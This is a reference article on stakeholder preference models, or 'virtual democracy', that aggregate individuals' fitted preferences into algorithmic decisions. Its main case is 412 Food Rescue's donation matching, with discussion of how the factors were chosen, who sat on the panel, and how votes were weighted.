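# Stakeholder preference models that make algorithmic decisions

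## How a personal preference model comes to decide

A stakeholder preference model is a formula or small program that predicts how a particular person would rank the options in a decision that concerns them. An organisation that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision can build a model for each of several people, run all the models on every new case, and merge the predicted rankings into one choice. These people are the decision's stakeholders, meaning anyone who runs, uses or is affected by whatever the organisation is automating. Computer scientists who study voting theory developed the method in the late 2010s. Most of the work since then concerns who should get something scarce, such as a donated kidney or a carload of bread.

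### From one donation to a decision

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and other donors with surplus food. For each call, a staff dispatcher picks a charity and a volunteer drives the food there. Suppose a grocer calls and three charities could use the food. Charity *a* is 12 minutes away, in a neighbourhood with a 12% poverty rate. Charity *b* is 24 minutes away, where the rate is 30%, and charity *c* is 36 minutes away, where it is 36%. Charity *a* is easiest on the volunteer, but charity *c* has the greatest need. Somebody has to judge how many minutes of driving a poorer neighbourhood is worth, because no calculation can settle it. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked donors, charities, volunteers and staff to make this judgment, and built a procedure to turn their answers into a program.

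The procedure starts by collecting judgments through pairwise comparisons. In each one, a participant sees two imaginary charities, each described by a handful of factors (recorded facts such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last delivery), and picks the one that should get the food. Each person makes roughly 100 comparisons, according to *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper on the mathematics.

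Next, a fitting program looks for the formula that best reproduces those answers. In the food study the formula is a weighted sum. If *x* is the list of an option's factors and β the list of one person's weights, the model gives the option the number

utility(*x*) = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₙxₙ*

and predicts that the person prefers whichever option has the higher number. Economists call such a number a utility, and the word can mislead here. A volunteer's model does not measure what the volunteer gets out of a delivery. It measures how good the delivery would be for everyone concerned, as that volunteer judges it. People also contradict themselves, so the fitting treats each answer as a noisy reading: it assumes that the utility a person acts on at any moment is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the formula's value. Two options with nearly equal utilities can then come out either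 way without upsetting the weights much.

This invented example uses two factors, though the real models used up to eight. Both are scaled so that 60 minutes of driving counts as 1 and a poverty rate of 60% counts as 1. A volunteer's answers yield a weight of −4 for travel time and +2 for poverty, while a staff member's answers yield −2 and +3. The volunteer's model gives charity *a* a utility of (−4 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.2) = −0.4. The same calculation for the other two charities gives the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, while the staff member's model ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Neither person has answered a question about these three charities, but once the weights exist, a model can rank every charity on the organisation's books, which in Pittsburgh meant hundreds.

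The two rankings disagree, so the procedure needs an aggregation rule, a method for turning many rankings or utilities into one decision. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count. With *m* options on the list, each voter gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k*. In other words, an option earns one point for every option below it, and the points from all voters add up to its score. Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with exactly this pair of rankings:

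| Charity | Volunteer's model | Staff member's model | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | utility −0.4, 1st, 2 points | utility 0.2, 3rd, 0 points | 2 |
| *b* | utility −0.6, 2nd, 1 point | utility 0.7, 1st, 2 points | 3 |
| *c* | utility −1.2, 3rd, 0 points | utility 0.6, 2nd, 1 point | 1 |

Charity *b* wins, with *a* second and *c* last. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between *a* and *b*. The Borda count favours *b*, which is acceptable to both voters, because the volunteer's model ranks it second while the staff member's model ranks *a* last.

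The rule ignores the size of the gaps between options. In the staff member's model, the gap between *b* and *c* is tiny, yet it is worth one point, the same as the much wider gap between *c* and *a*. The outcome also depends on which options are on the list. If *c*, which nobody ranked first, is removed, *a* and *b* tie with one point each.

The last step is to act on the ranking or to show it to somebody. Kahng and colleagues describe the goal of the Pittsburgh project as an algorithm that would make the matching decisions automatically. The tool in *WeBuildAI* instead displays the twelve highest-scoring charities, with some explanation of why each is listed, and the dispatcher picks one.

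### Why people do not vote on every case

With a personal preference model, a stakeholder answers about a hundred comparisons once instead of voting on every decision. Asking stakeholders directly would work well enough for one donation, but Lee and colleagues report that each dispatcher handled over 100 donations on a busy day. If the fifteen people who completed all the individual sessions of their study had voted on 100 donations, they would have had to fill in 1,500 ballots in a day, each with a long list of charities to rank. As Kahng and colleagues note, voters have to spend time on a vote, and preferably inform themselves, every time a new dilemma comes up.

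The reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer differ by domain, according to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). A self-driving car about to crash has no time to consult anybody. The choice of a single online advertisement is too trivial to bother a person with, although millions of such choices together may matter a good deal. Food donations are much like advertisements in this respect, since one carload of bread changes little but a year of carloads determines which neighbourhoods eat better.

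The reason is different in kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches the whole pool for the best set of swaps. No human could do this search by hand, and the question of which patient should come first arises during it, so the moral judgment has to be in the program before the search begins.

The models' votes are predictions, and Kahng and colleagues report that their food-donation models averaged about 90% accuracy on single comparisons, so roughly one predicted choice in ten is wrong. A model also can't account for anything outside its factors. A volunteer voting in person could say that the road to the shelter is closed this week, or could have changed their mind since answering the questions.

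### What separates the method from a survey, and from one pooled model

Organisations often consult people about algorithms, usually through interviews, workshops or questionnaires, and somebody then has to turn the answers into code. Lee and colleagues point to an earlier design process, for automated editing programs on Wikipedia, in which designers gathered stakeholders' opinions, interpreted them, and made the trade-offs themselves. A stated principle leaves most of the decision open. Nearly everyone at a food charity will agree that need should count, but they will disagree about whether it justifies ten extra minutes of driving or forty. After a conventional survey, the designer chooses that number, whereas a personal model derives it from the person's own choices.

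This narrows the designers' discretion but does not eliminate it. At 412 Food Rescue, the researchers chose the factors, keeping those that participants had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. They left out each charity's type and address because these could hint at the race, gender or age of the people it serves and so invite biased answers. That may well have been the right decision, but the researchers made it, and participants could not give weight to anything left off the list.

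The other shortcut is to pool everybody's comparisons and fit a single formula to them, which takes less work and needs far fewer answers per person. For the volunteer and the staff member in the example, the pooled weights would fall somewhere between their individual weights. The result might be sensible, but it wouldn't show that the two disagreed. A developer also couldn't give staff a larger share of the votes than donors, or show the volunteer a formula for her own preferences and ask whether it is right. Lee and colleagues did all of these things in Pittsburgh, which required a separate model for each person.

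In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) tested whether keeping preference models separate leads to better decisions. They used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They trained one model per country, had the models vote on newly generated dilemmas, and compared the outcomes with those of a single model trained on an equal number of answers from every country. Where the countries' preferences differed appreciably, voting spread satisfaction much more evenly than the single model did.

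That is encouraging, but it is not a test of the Pittsburgh procedure. The voters were countries rather than people, and the dilemmas were simulated. More importantly, the voting rules were designed so that a group that makes up 20% of the voters, and whose members agree with each other, gets its way in about 20% of the decisions. Neither the Borda count nor the common practice of taking the most popular option each time guarantees this. Chandak and colleagues note that under the common practice, a fixed bloc of 51% that always agrees gets its way in every decision. They also cite a 2023 criticism by Feffer and colleagues that existing systems of this kind give majority opinion too much weight. So separate models preserve the information that a minority exists, but whether that minority ever wins a decision depends on the aggregation rule.

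### Where the idea came from

In a 2017 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested "letting our *models* of multiple people's moral values *vote*" on the options at hand. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a working version of this idea in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). They argued that philosophers have disagreed about ethical principles for centuries and show no sign of agreeing, so a machine that must act in the meantime could reasonably aggregate what people think about the case at hand.

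Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine website's data, which contain 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. A car has only a fraction of a second to react, too little time to consult a model of each person, so they first condensed the individual models into a single summary model for the car to consult. They intended the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law gave no answer. They ran it on synthetic data and on the website's dilemmas, but never in a car.

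The food project began in 2017 and shares several authors with the car study, but its conditions were much easier. At most a few dozen stakeholders took part, and a dispatcher can wait a few seconds, so the program could run every personal model on every donation. Kahng and colleagues explained the method's current name, *virtual democracy*, when writing about this project. The models are virtual voters that stand in for "flesh and blood voters". "Voting" here means only that a program computes a ranking and an aggregation rule counts it.

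Later papers apply the name broadly. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) lists self-driving cars, food rescue and kidney exchange as the standard examples. Chandak and colleagues give much the same list and call the systems proofs of concept. The kidney study, which ran in parallel with the car study, fits the name poorly because, as Noothigattu and colleagues observed at the time, it involves no voting.

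Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online respondents to choose between fictional patients, then used everyone's answers to estimate one weight for each of eight patient profiles. By the distinction drawn above, this is a pooled model. In simulation, the weights only broke ties when several sets of swaps would give a kidney to the same, largest possible number of patients. The researchers said that a real exchange would need doctors, patients and policy-makers to help set the weights.

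412 Food Rescue, like kidney exchange, is one of three cases that recur throughout this reference. For each donation, the personal models rank the charities, and the combined ranking serves as a recommendation to a human dispatcher. Participants tried the tool on a researcher's laptop, and the researchers tested the algorithm on records of past donations.

The third case is the most recent and departs furthest from the original method. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, fitted a personal model for each of 26 volunteers from academic communities, using an average of about 40 comparisons per person. The volunteers compared overall results that a transplant system might produce in a year, such as more life-years gained against fewer deaths on the waiting list, rather than individual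 patients. The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights, used an optimisation program to search for an allocation policy that scored well by that average, and then ran the policy in simulation on records from 2019. When a heart becomes available, this policy selects the patient, and the personal models affect the choice only through the averaged weights used to find the policy.

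## Setting the decision, the facts and the degree of control

Before stakeholders answer any comparisons, someone decides what the comparisons are about, which facts they show and how far the answers will bind the organisation. In Pittsburgh, the researchers and the charity made most of these choices, drawing on earlier interviews with the people concerned.

### What the charity needed to decide

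412 Food Rescue opened in March 2015 to collect food that shops, caterers and universities would otherwise throw away, such as dented tins and unsold bread. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, describe how its community manager matched this food to recipients with help from one intern. She noted the type and amount of food, thought of organisations within about thirty minutes' drive that could take it, and weighed their size, need and how long they had waited. Twenty sandwiches, for example, went to an organisation with few clients so that everyone there could have some.

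She admitted that, with 238 organisations to remember, she lost track of some that had received nothing for a while. She also suspected that she sent too much to places that answered the phone promptly or had staff she liked. By the 2019 study, a few dispatchers shared the work each day, but they were still overloaded, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues attribute this imbalance to convenience and memory rather than a policy.

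The charity wanted a program that would lighten the dispatchers' load and distribute the food more fairly. Fairness could mean spreading donations evenly or favouring the neediest. An even spread would correct the skew but give a pantry in a comfortable suburb as much as one in a poor district, while favouring the neediest would leave the distribution uneven on purpose. Lee and colleagues define equity as giving to recipients with greater need, and efficiency as a short distance between donor and recipient. Equity and efficiency conflict because donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would send more food to well-off neighbourhoods. Putting need first would make it harder for staff to find volunteers.

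The 2017 interviews had turned up alternatives to asking which charity should get a given donation. One member of the public suggested that recipient organisations talk to each other in real time and decide who needed the food most. The researchers considered letting each donor say where its donations should go. Some recipients cared as much about regular deliveries as about fair ones, which suggests using a timetable. The Pittsburgh team still asked about single deliveries, while the heart transplant researchers later asked about a year's results.

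The sessions were spread over a year. In the first, which lasted an hour, participants answered 40 to 50 comparisons. In the second, they wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 people who wanted to update their models then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons online. In the third, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes, they chose between the fitted formula and their own rules. In the fourth, they saw other groups' models and tried the dispatcher's tool. Five participants also attended a one-hour workshop on combining the models. The researchers paid $10 an hour, but 8 of the 23 participants dropped out after the early sessions when their jobs or schedules changed. A similar project will probably lose a similar share of its participants.

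### From interviews to eight factors

The factors came from the 2017 interviews, in which Lee and colleagues spoke to 31 people: staff, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations, food pantry clients and members of the public. The interviewers showed each person three possible rules: send food to the nearest organisation, hold a lottery with equal chances, or hold a lottery that gives needier organisations better odds. All three applied only after the program had removed any organisation that was closed or had no use for the food. A facts list for personal models needs the same filter, because a weighted sum could otherwise choose a closed organisation if the poverty rate were high enough.

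The interviewers then asked people to rank the facts that might show how needy an organisation was. Three people from recipient organisations refused. One said they could not judge between people who had been hungry "for 10 years or 10 weeks". There was also a complaint that neighbourhood income gives a false picture of people whom gentrification has forced to move.

For the model-building study, Lee and colleagues cut the interviewees' suggestions down to eight factors:

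| Factor | What it records | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Expected drive from donor to recipient | 0 to over 60 minutes |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month | 0 to 1,000 (average 350) |
| Food access | Federal rating of access to fresh, healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood | Normal, low or extremely low |
| Income level | Median household income in that neighbourhood | 0 to over $100,000 (median $41,283) |
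| Poverty rate | Share of people there below the federal poverty line | 0 to 60% (average 23%) |
| Last donation | Weeks since the charity last sent food | 1 to 12 weeks, or never |
| Total donations | Carloads received in the past three months | 0 to 12 |
| Donation type | Whether the food is common (bread, produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared meals) | Two categories |

Unlike the other factors, donation type describes the food, so it has the same value for every charity that might receive a particular donation and cancels out in a weighted sum. It can matter only by changing how much the other factors count, for example if someone would send meat further than bread. For participants who considered donation type, the researchers fitted two formulas, one for common food and one for uncommon food.

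The eight factors left out some things that interviewees cared about, such as how fast an organisation could hand out food, which matters a good deal when the food is about to spoil. The neighbourhood figures stayed in despite the complaint about gentrification, presumably because census data cover every neighbourhood and no comparable data exist on each charity's clients.

The researchers hid addresses because they feared that showing them would bias the answers. The 2017 interviews lend this decision some support, since one volunteer was wary of certain parts of the city because she often had her son in the car. Another volunteer had objected to sending food to the nearest organisation because of where Black residents lived: "we are pushed out because we don't live close to the donation area." Even with addresses hidden, travel time is still a factor and can count against those neighbourhoods.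 Because the researchers also hid the type of organisation, a participant who believes that shelters should get cooked meals first, since their clients have no kitchens, cannot build this into a model.

### How much control the answers carry

Lee and colleagues distinguish three degrees of control, which they call closed, mediated and direct governance.

Under closed governance, an organisation designs the algorithm from its own data and assumptions. This is the cheapest approach, and it makes sense when people already accept a measure as legitimate. If the charity had only wanted to minimise driving time, it would not have needed anybody's moral judgment. It also relies on trust that the organisation has already earned. Lee and colleagues give the example of Boston, where policymakers and developers tried to reduce racial disparities with software that scheduled school start times. They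 overlooked constraints that mattered to the people affected, and the city did not adopt the schedule after protests.

With mediated governance, stakeholders supply information and the designers decide what to do with it. The information can come from interviews, or from a full set of personal models that the designers study and then set aside. This suits an organisation that wants to know what people think while keeping full control of the design.

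Direct governance puts the stakeholders' input into the program, so the organisation gives up some control. Lee and colleagues recommend it where the service depends on people's trust and willingness to take part, where the procedure has to be especially fair, or where a community already runs itself, as on the discussion site Reddit. 412 Food Rescue fits this description well because its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance, and its drivers are volunteers who can ignore any trip they dislike.

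The Pittsburgh project mixed these degrees of control. Stakeholders controlled the weights directly, but they influenced the list of factors only through researchers, who interpreted the interviews and chose the factors. The dispatcher still made the final choice of charity. In 2017, one food pantry client had suggested that people vote on which factors count as need, which would have given stakeholders direct control over the list as well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their views may have influenced how they interpreted participants' input on the factors and on who the stakeholders were. They planned an online system where participants could comment on both.

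### When people reject the menu

A system that only collects preferences cannot record a person's objection to the question itself. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) argues this using the algorithm that San Francisco's school district introduced in 2011 to assign children to schools. Families could rank any of 72 elementary schools, and the algorithm satisfied their rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and more equal access to good schools. By 2018 the schools had become more segregated, and the board voted to redesign the system.

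Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that the options were much less equal than they looked. Parents without a car, or without time to commute with their child, could not use many of the schools because the district ran few bus routes. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for them. Parents could not express that preference by ranking existing schools. A better formula for combining the rankings would not have helped, since the schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

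The parallel with personal models is only partial. San Francisco parents ranked schools for their own children, whereas stakeholders in Pittsburgh judged what would be best for everyone. They also weighted factors and never ranked charities by name. Robertson and Salehi recommend something similar for schools, because a careful choice of factors might leave less room for stereotypes about particular schools. But participants can still choose only among the options they are given. The three interviewees who refused to rank need had rejected the idea that one hungry group has a better claim than another, and a pairwise comparison requires that judgment.

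One reply is that the food must go somewhere before it spoils. If nobody ranks the charities, the dispatcher will send it to whichever one comes to mind, which is how the distribution became so uneven. This is a good answer for food but a much weaker one for school places, because a district has years to add bus routes or improve its schools.

Another reply is that a list of factors can broaden people's thinking. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed a researcher who had built models of stakeholders' preferences for allocating resources. The researcher said that some participants might start out caring only about resources near them, then begin to wonder during the comparisons whether poverty should count too. By the end, many had quite different priorities. They may have learned from the comparisons, or they may have been swayed by repeatedly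 seeing "poverty rate" on the screen, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

The most direct remedy is to let people change which factors they can weigh. Robertson and Salehi propose that families discuss which school factors should be available before anyone sets weights. They also want families to have tools for testing a policy's likely effects. In 2014 San Francisco officials had such a tool, though families did not. Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, showed the officials simulations of a plan to give local pupils priority over pupils from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that the change would hinder equal access, and the officials rejected it.

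The Pittsburgh participants had unusual influence for an AI project, since they came back several times and their answers set the weights. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods. All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface, but only 8 involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence technical choices such as the model's features or objective. Of the 68 projects that asked stakeholders for their preferences or values, 57 consulted them only once.

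None of the 80 projects let stakeholders rule out AI altogether. This is limited evidence that stakeholders rarely get that choice, because the reviewers searched for papers about AI systems and would probably have missed a community that had talked its partners out of building one.

A more recent review, *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the imbalance starts early. It examined 37 projects, including the Pittsburgh study, and found that researchers usually initiated recruitment, although in a few cases communities had brought them the problem. Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, three of whom said that tools they had made for non-profits were no longer in use. Sometimes the researchers had moved to other universities, and sometimes the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm useless. The interview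 sample is small and does not include the communities these researchers worked with.

### Testing whether a decision fits

Several questions can show whether a decision suits personal models before an organisation spends a year on sessions.

- Does the decision recur, and do the same facts describe the options each time? Matching donated food passes easily. Choosing the site of one new school does not, and residents can vote on that themselves.
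- Do people disagree about values? If everyone wants the shortest drive, a route planner is enough.
- Can a short list of facts capture most of what matters? The Pittsburgh study used eight, and Lee and colleagues say that algorithms with hundreds of factors would need further research. The organisation must also expect to keep recording those facts in the same way, given what happened to the tools that Kim and colleagues heard about.
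- Is there time to run the models? The Pittsburgh program took about five seconds per donation. Lee and colleagues exclude decisions that must come in under a second.
- Do the stakeholders have roughly equal power and resources? Robertson and Salehi accept that combining preferences can build trust under those conditions, and cite the Pittsburgh study in support. They are far more doubtful where the stakes are high and some groups have long had less say. Lee and colleagues do not know how the method would perform among people with polarised opinions. Voting might be the only way to reach a decision, or the two sides might have to debate in the open first.
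- Do people accept the options? The organisation should ask before it settles the factors, and it should write down who refuses to take part and why. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping such records because they can show which communities are missing from a project. If most objectors want the same thing, such as a bus route, the organisation should consider providing it before building anything.
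- Will the organisation follow an answer it dislikes, including a request not to automate the decision? An organisation that would not should choose mediated control and tell participants so before the first session.

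## Choosing stakeholder groups and their voting weights

After choosing the question the models will answer, an organisation has to decide which groups get a model and how many votes each model casts. A group can affect the ranking only if it has a model, and even then its effect may be very small.

### The panel at 412 Food Rescue

Lee and colleagues built models for four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors. All three staff members who oversaw donation matching took part. To find the other participants, the charity emailed its contact list. The researchers answered replies in the order they arrived, asked about each person's experience and organisation to get a mix, and stopped at five to eight people per group.

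This produced 23 models. Three came from staff, eight from recipient organisations, six from volunteers (one of them shared by a married couple) and six from donors. The recipient organisations included food pantries, a home-delivered meals service, an after-school programme and an animal shelter. Half of the donors worked in school dining services.

Of the 24 participants who helped build the models, 23 were white and one was Asian. Sixteen filled in an optional questionnaire, and 14 of those had at least a bachelor's degree. Their median household income was $62,500, compared with $41,283 for the neighbourhoods in the study's income factor. Lee and colleagues say that the panel reflects the people who volunteer and work for non-profits in Pittsburgh, which they describe as a result of self-selection. They add that volunteering for the charity requires a car and free time.

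That explains the panel's make-up but doesn't justify it. People who run food charities can differ a lot from the people who eat the food. In 2017, researchers on the same project interviewed five clients of a food pantry, four of whom were Black. The recipient organisations were also an odd sample. Seven of the eight served people, and only two of those seven worked in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate above the 23% average. One of the two, the after-school programme, dropped out early. The largest organisation, a pantry with 500 clients a month, served an area where the poverty rate was 5%. Perhaps organisations in richer areas have more staff free to answer email, though the study didn't test this.

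Stakeholders in this field often select themselves or are chosen by the researchers. In 74 of the 80 participatory AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project leads chose the stakeholders. Only six projects built relationships with community groups and let those guide the choice. One researcher told them, with some regret, that the team had started with "the people we could easily contact" and left out the people it most wanted to help.

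Projects based on public deliberation often choose participants by random sample, while participatory design deliberately seeks out people with little power. Random sampling works poorly for a panel this small. If 20% of a charity's volunteers were Black, a random draw of six would contain no Black volunteer about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). An organisation that wants particular experience on the panel should reserve places for it and recruit people directly. 412 Food Rescue had already approached people directly to find delivery drivers. One Black volunteer said in 2017 that the charity had approached her because it needed drivers who would go into Black neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues planned targeted recruitment for their next version.

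### The clients who had no model

Lee and colleagues did not include a model for the people who ate the donated food. They give three reasons, and each can be tested against their own evidence.

They argue first that clients know too little about food rescue to weigh its effects on everyone involved. Pantries generally don't display where their food comes from, and the 2017 interviews confirm that clients rarely knew. But the comparisons required little knowledge of logistics, and a separate page explained each factor. In 2017 the researchers had put similar questions about fairness to members of the public in cafés, who knew even less. Donors also see nothing of a delivery once the food has left the building, so participants gave them fewer votes rather than leaving them out.

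The practical reason is stronger. The charity had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. The recipient organisations often lacked reliable details too, and some clients have no regular access to email or a phone. This makes a year of sessions hard to arrange, but a single session is easier. In 2017, Lee and colleagues found clients by going to a pantry, with the director's permission, and talking to each for about fifteen minutes in the queue. Building a model takes longer, about an hour of comparisons. However, the final program kept the models of all eight participants who left early, seven of whom had completed only the first modelling session. By the same standard, one paid hour at the pantry would have been enough to give a client a model.

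The third reason is that staff at recipient organisations know their clients and could speak for them. The 2017 interviews are most useful here, because both groups answered the same question. All five clients thought it fairest to favour organisations with greater need, and said that living far from fresh food or having a low-income job should improve a person's chances. Most of the five people from recipient organisations agreed at first, but three of the five refused to rank needs. Lee and colleagues conclude that most recipient staff leaned towards giving every organisation an equal chance, and suggest that people who meet clients every day see hardships that a list of factors misses.

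That may make the staff wise judges, but it also means they gave their own view rather than their clients'. The samples are tiny and all five clients used one pantry, so the gap might close in a larger study. The 2019 results give another reason for caution, because the charity's staff misjudged its volunteers despite dealing with them all the time. Staff commonly assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one gave driving time no more weight than the recipients' needs. One staff member wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who minded the driving. Recipient staff could misjudge their clients in the same way.

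Some projects have to use stand-ins for their stakeholders. Delgado and colleagues spoke to a researcher whose stakeholders included children, who could not legally make the decisions themselves. They also found teachers standing in for children, actors for patients, and a company's employees for customers of a similar background. Projects can also need stand-ins because they have too many stakeholders to consult directly. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a theoretical paper on collective control of AI, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count the affected public as stakeholders, but accept that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators may have to represent them.

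*Which Humans?* (2025) warns that child welfare systems designed without caseworkers, foster families and young people in care can produce decisions that endanger those young people. If a project has to use stand-ins for clients, it can at least check how well they predict clients' answers. Each stand-in could answer the comparisons twice, once with their own judgment and once as they think a client would. The project could then compare the second set with a few real clients' answers to the same questions.

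### How many votes each person received

Lee and colleagues asked participants whether every stakeholder's opinion should count equally. All but one said the weight should depend on the person's role. They then proposed voting weights (each group's share of the total votes). The researchers averaged the proposals to set each group's share of 100 votes, which they divided evenly among the group's models.

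| Group | Models | Group's share of votes | Votes per model | Group's share if every model counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 26% |

Each staff member's model counted as much as the models of five recipient organisations or eight donors. Thirteen of the 15 respondents gave staff the largest share, because staff manage the operation and know the most about the whole system. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last, and the donors themselves agreed, since they play no part once the food has left them. Recipients were given a share because a delivery is useless if the recipient won't accept it, and volunteers because they meet both donors and recipients.

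The weights multiply the points that each model awards under the Borda count. In the earlier example, where the volunteer's model ranked the charities *a*, *b*, *c* and the staff member's ranked them *b*, *c*, *a*, the scores were 2, 3 and 1. With 3.2 votes for the volunteer and 15.3 for the staff member, they become:

- *a*: 2 × 3.2 = 6.4
- *b*: (1 × 3.2) + (2 × 15.3) = 33.8
- *c*: 1 × 15.3 = 15.3

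Charity *b* still wins, but *c* now ranks above *a*. The volunteer's first choice would win only if the volunteer had more than twice as many votes as the staff member.

A group's share of the votes is also a poor guide to its influence. Suppose only two charities are available and every group is unanimous. Staff, with 46%, can't win alone, but they win with the support of any one other group. The other three groups can beat staff only if they all agree, which gives them 54%. So donors, with 11%, can change the result in exactly the same situations as recipients, with 24%. Real rankings cover hundreds of charities and the members of a group disagree, so influence in Pittsburgh would not follow this pattern exactly, but doubling a group's votes still may not double its influence.

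The eight people who left early, four of them donors, still had models in the program. Together, the eight held about 19.5 of the 100 votes, although none of them had attended the session where people compared their two models and chose one. The participants probably didn't notice this consequence of the vote weights. No live delivery depended on these votes.

### Grounds for giving some people more votes

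The simplest rule gives every person the same vote. Voting theorists call this anonymity, because the result can't depend on who cast which vote. The heart transplant researchers in effect used this rule when they averaged the weights of their 26 volunteers. It suits a panel that is a fair sample of one population. In Pittsburgh, the rule would have based each group's share of the votes on how many participants it had, rather than on a judgment about who deserves a say. Recipient organisations would have had 35% of the votes because eight of them joined, and staff 13% because only three people did the job.

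It also matters which people are being counted. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026), which concerns how to combine different groups' priorities when evaluating AI systems, suggests population size as one basis for a group's weight. Its formula for the overall importance of a measure *k* is

overall weight*ₖ* = (*a*₁*w*₁*ₖ* + *a*₂*w*₂*ₖ* + …) ÷ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

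where *w* is the importance that a group gives the measure and *a* is the importance of the group. The paper notes that no group can dominate unless its *a* explicitly gives it more authority, though this holds only if all groups state their priorities on a common scale. If *a* were the number of people represented, the seven recipient organisations that serve people would speak for 1,170 clients a month and the staff for three people. The staff's views would all but vanish. Within the recipient group, meanwhile, the actual rule gave the same three votes to a programme with 20 clients and a pantry with 500.

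Another option is to give each of the four groups 25% of the vote. A staff member would have 8.3 votes, a recipient organisation 3.1, and a volunteer or donor 4.2. Equal weights protect small groups, but they give a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. If the researchers had combined donors and volunteers as "people who supply the service", the two would have shared a third of the votes instead of half. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, divides stakeholders into seven groups. Technical experts and academic researchers are separate groups, while all affected communities form one. With equal weights, the two expert groups together would have twice as many votes as the affected communities.

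Many people would give the most votes to those with the most at stake. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is the right standard for AI systems because a system can affect some stakeholders far more than others. On this view, recipients and their clients in Pittsburgh would get the most votes, followed by the volunteers who give up their time. One objection is that the comparisons require people to judge what would be best for everyone, and going without food doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of that. The reply is that people who must live with a decision have a claim to take part in it, even when others would judge it just as well.

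Participants mainly based the weights on knowledge, which instead supports a large share for staff, who see the whole operation. But knowing how to get a delivery across Pittsburgh on time is different from knowing how much a neighbourhood's poverty should count. Staff disagreed on that question, and their models gave different weights to poverty, income and food access. Some also favoured mid-sized organisations, while others favoured large ones. The process already uses staff knowledge in another way, because the dispatcher can overrule an impractical recommendation. Part of the staff's 46% share therefore arguably counts the same knowledge twice.

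The staff's responsibility for deliveries is a better argument for their vote. They have to find a driver for each trip and deal with the consequences when a delivery goes wrong, and volunteers may lose patience with a program that keeps sending them across the city. Lee and colleagues included the staff partly because they understand how food is collected, handled and delivered. Bachmann and colleagues' model, by contrast, does not count the organisation that controls an AI system as a stakeholder, because it already decides what the system will be. Removing the staff and rescaling the other groups would give recipients 44% of the vote, volunteers 35% and donors 20%.

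Some proposals combine these grounds in a formula. *The Last Vote* scores each group by adding terms for expertise, impact and a statistical measure of fit, each with its own multiplier. It then converts the scores into shares with an exponential function, so a group that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. A gap of 0.65 points would reproduce Pittsburgh's ratio of 46% to 24%. Somebody must still decide how many points expertise is worth, although the formula looks more objective than a show of hands. Even a small change in those points changes the votes considerably.

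None of these grounds is clearly best. For a service like 412 Food Rescue, stake and responsibility seem the most defensible. On those grounds, recipients, including clients, would get a substantial share of the voting weight, and staff would get less than 46%. Knowledge should count for more where the disputed question is technical.

### Who sets the weights, and when

Staff took part in the discussions that gave staff nearly half the votes, but self-interest can explain only part of that result. Lee and colleagues report average weights, not each person's proposal. Even if all three staff members among the 15 respondents had proposed 100% for staff, the other 12 would have had to propose 32.5% on average to reach the overall average of 46%. So the people outside the organisation also wanted staff to have far more than an equal share per person.

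They may have had reasons to be generous. The charity had invited them, and the recipients depended on it for food. At least one staff member attended the workshop where five participants first discussed the weights. Most of the others answered in individual sessions with a researcher, where it should have been easier to speak frankly, though people may defer to an organisation they admire even in private.

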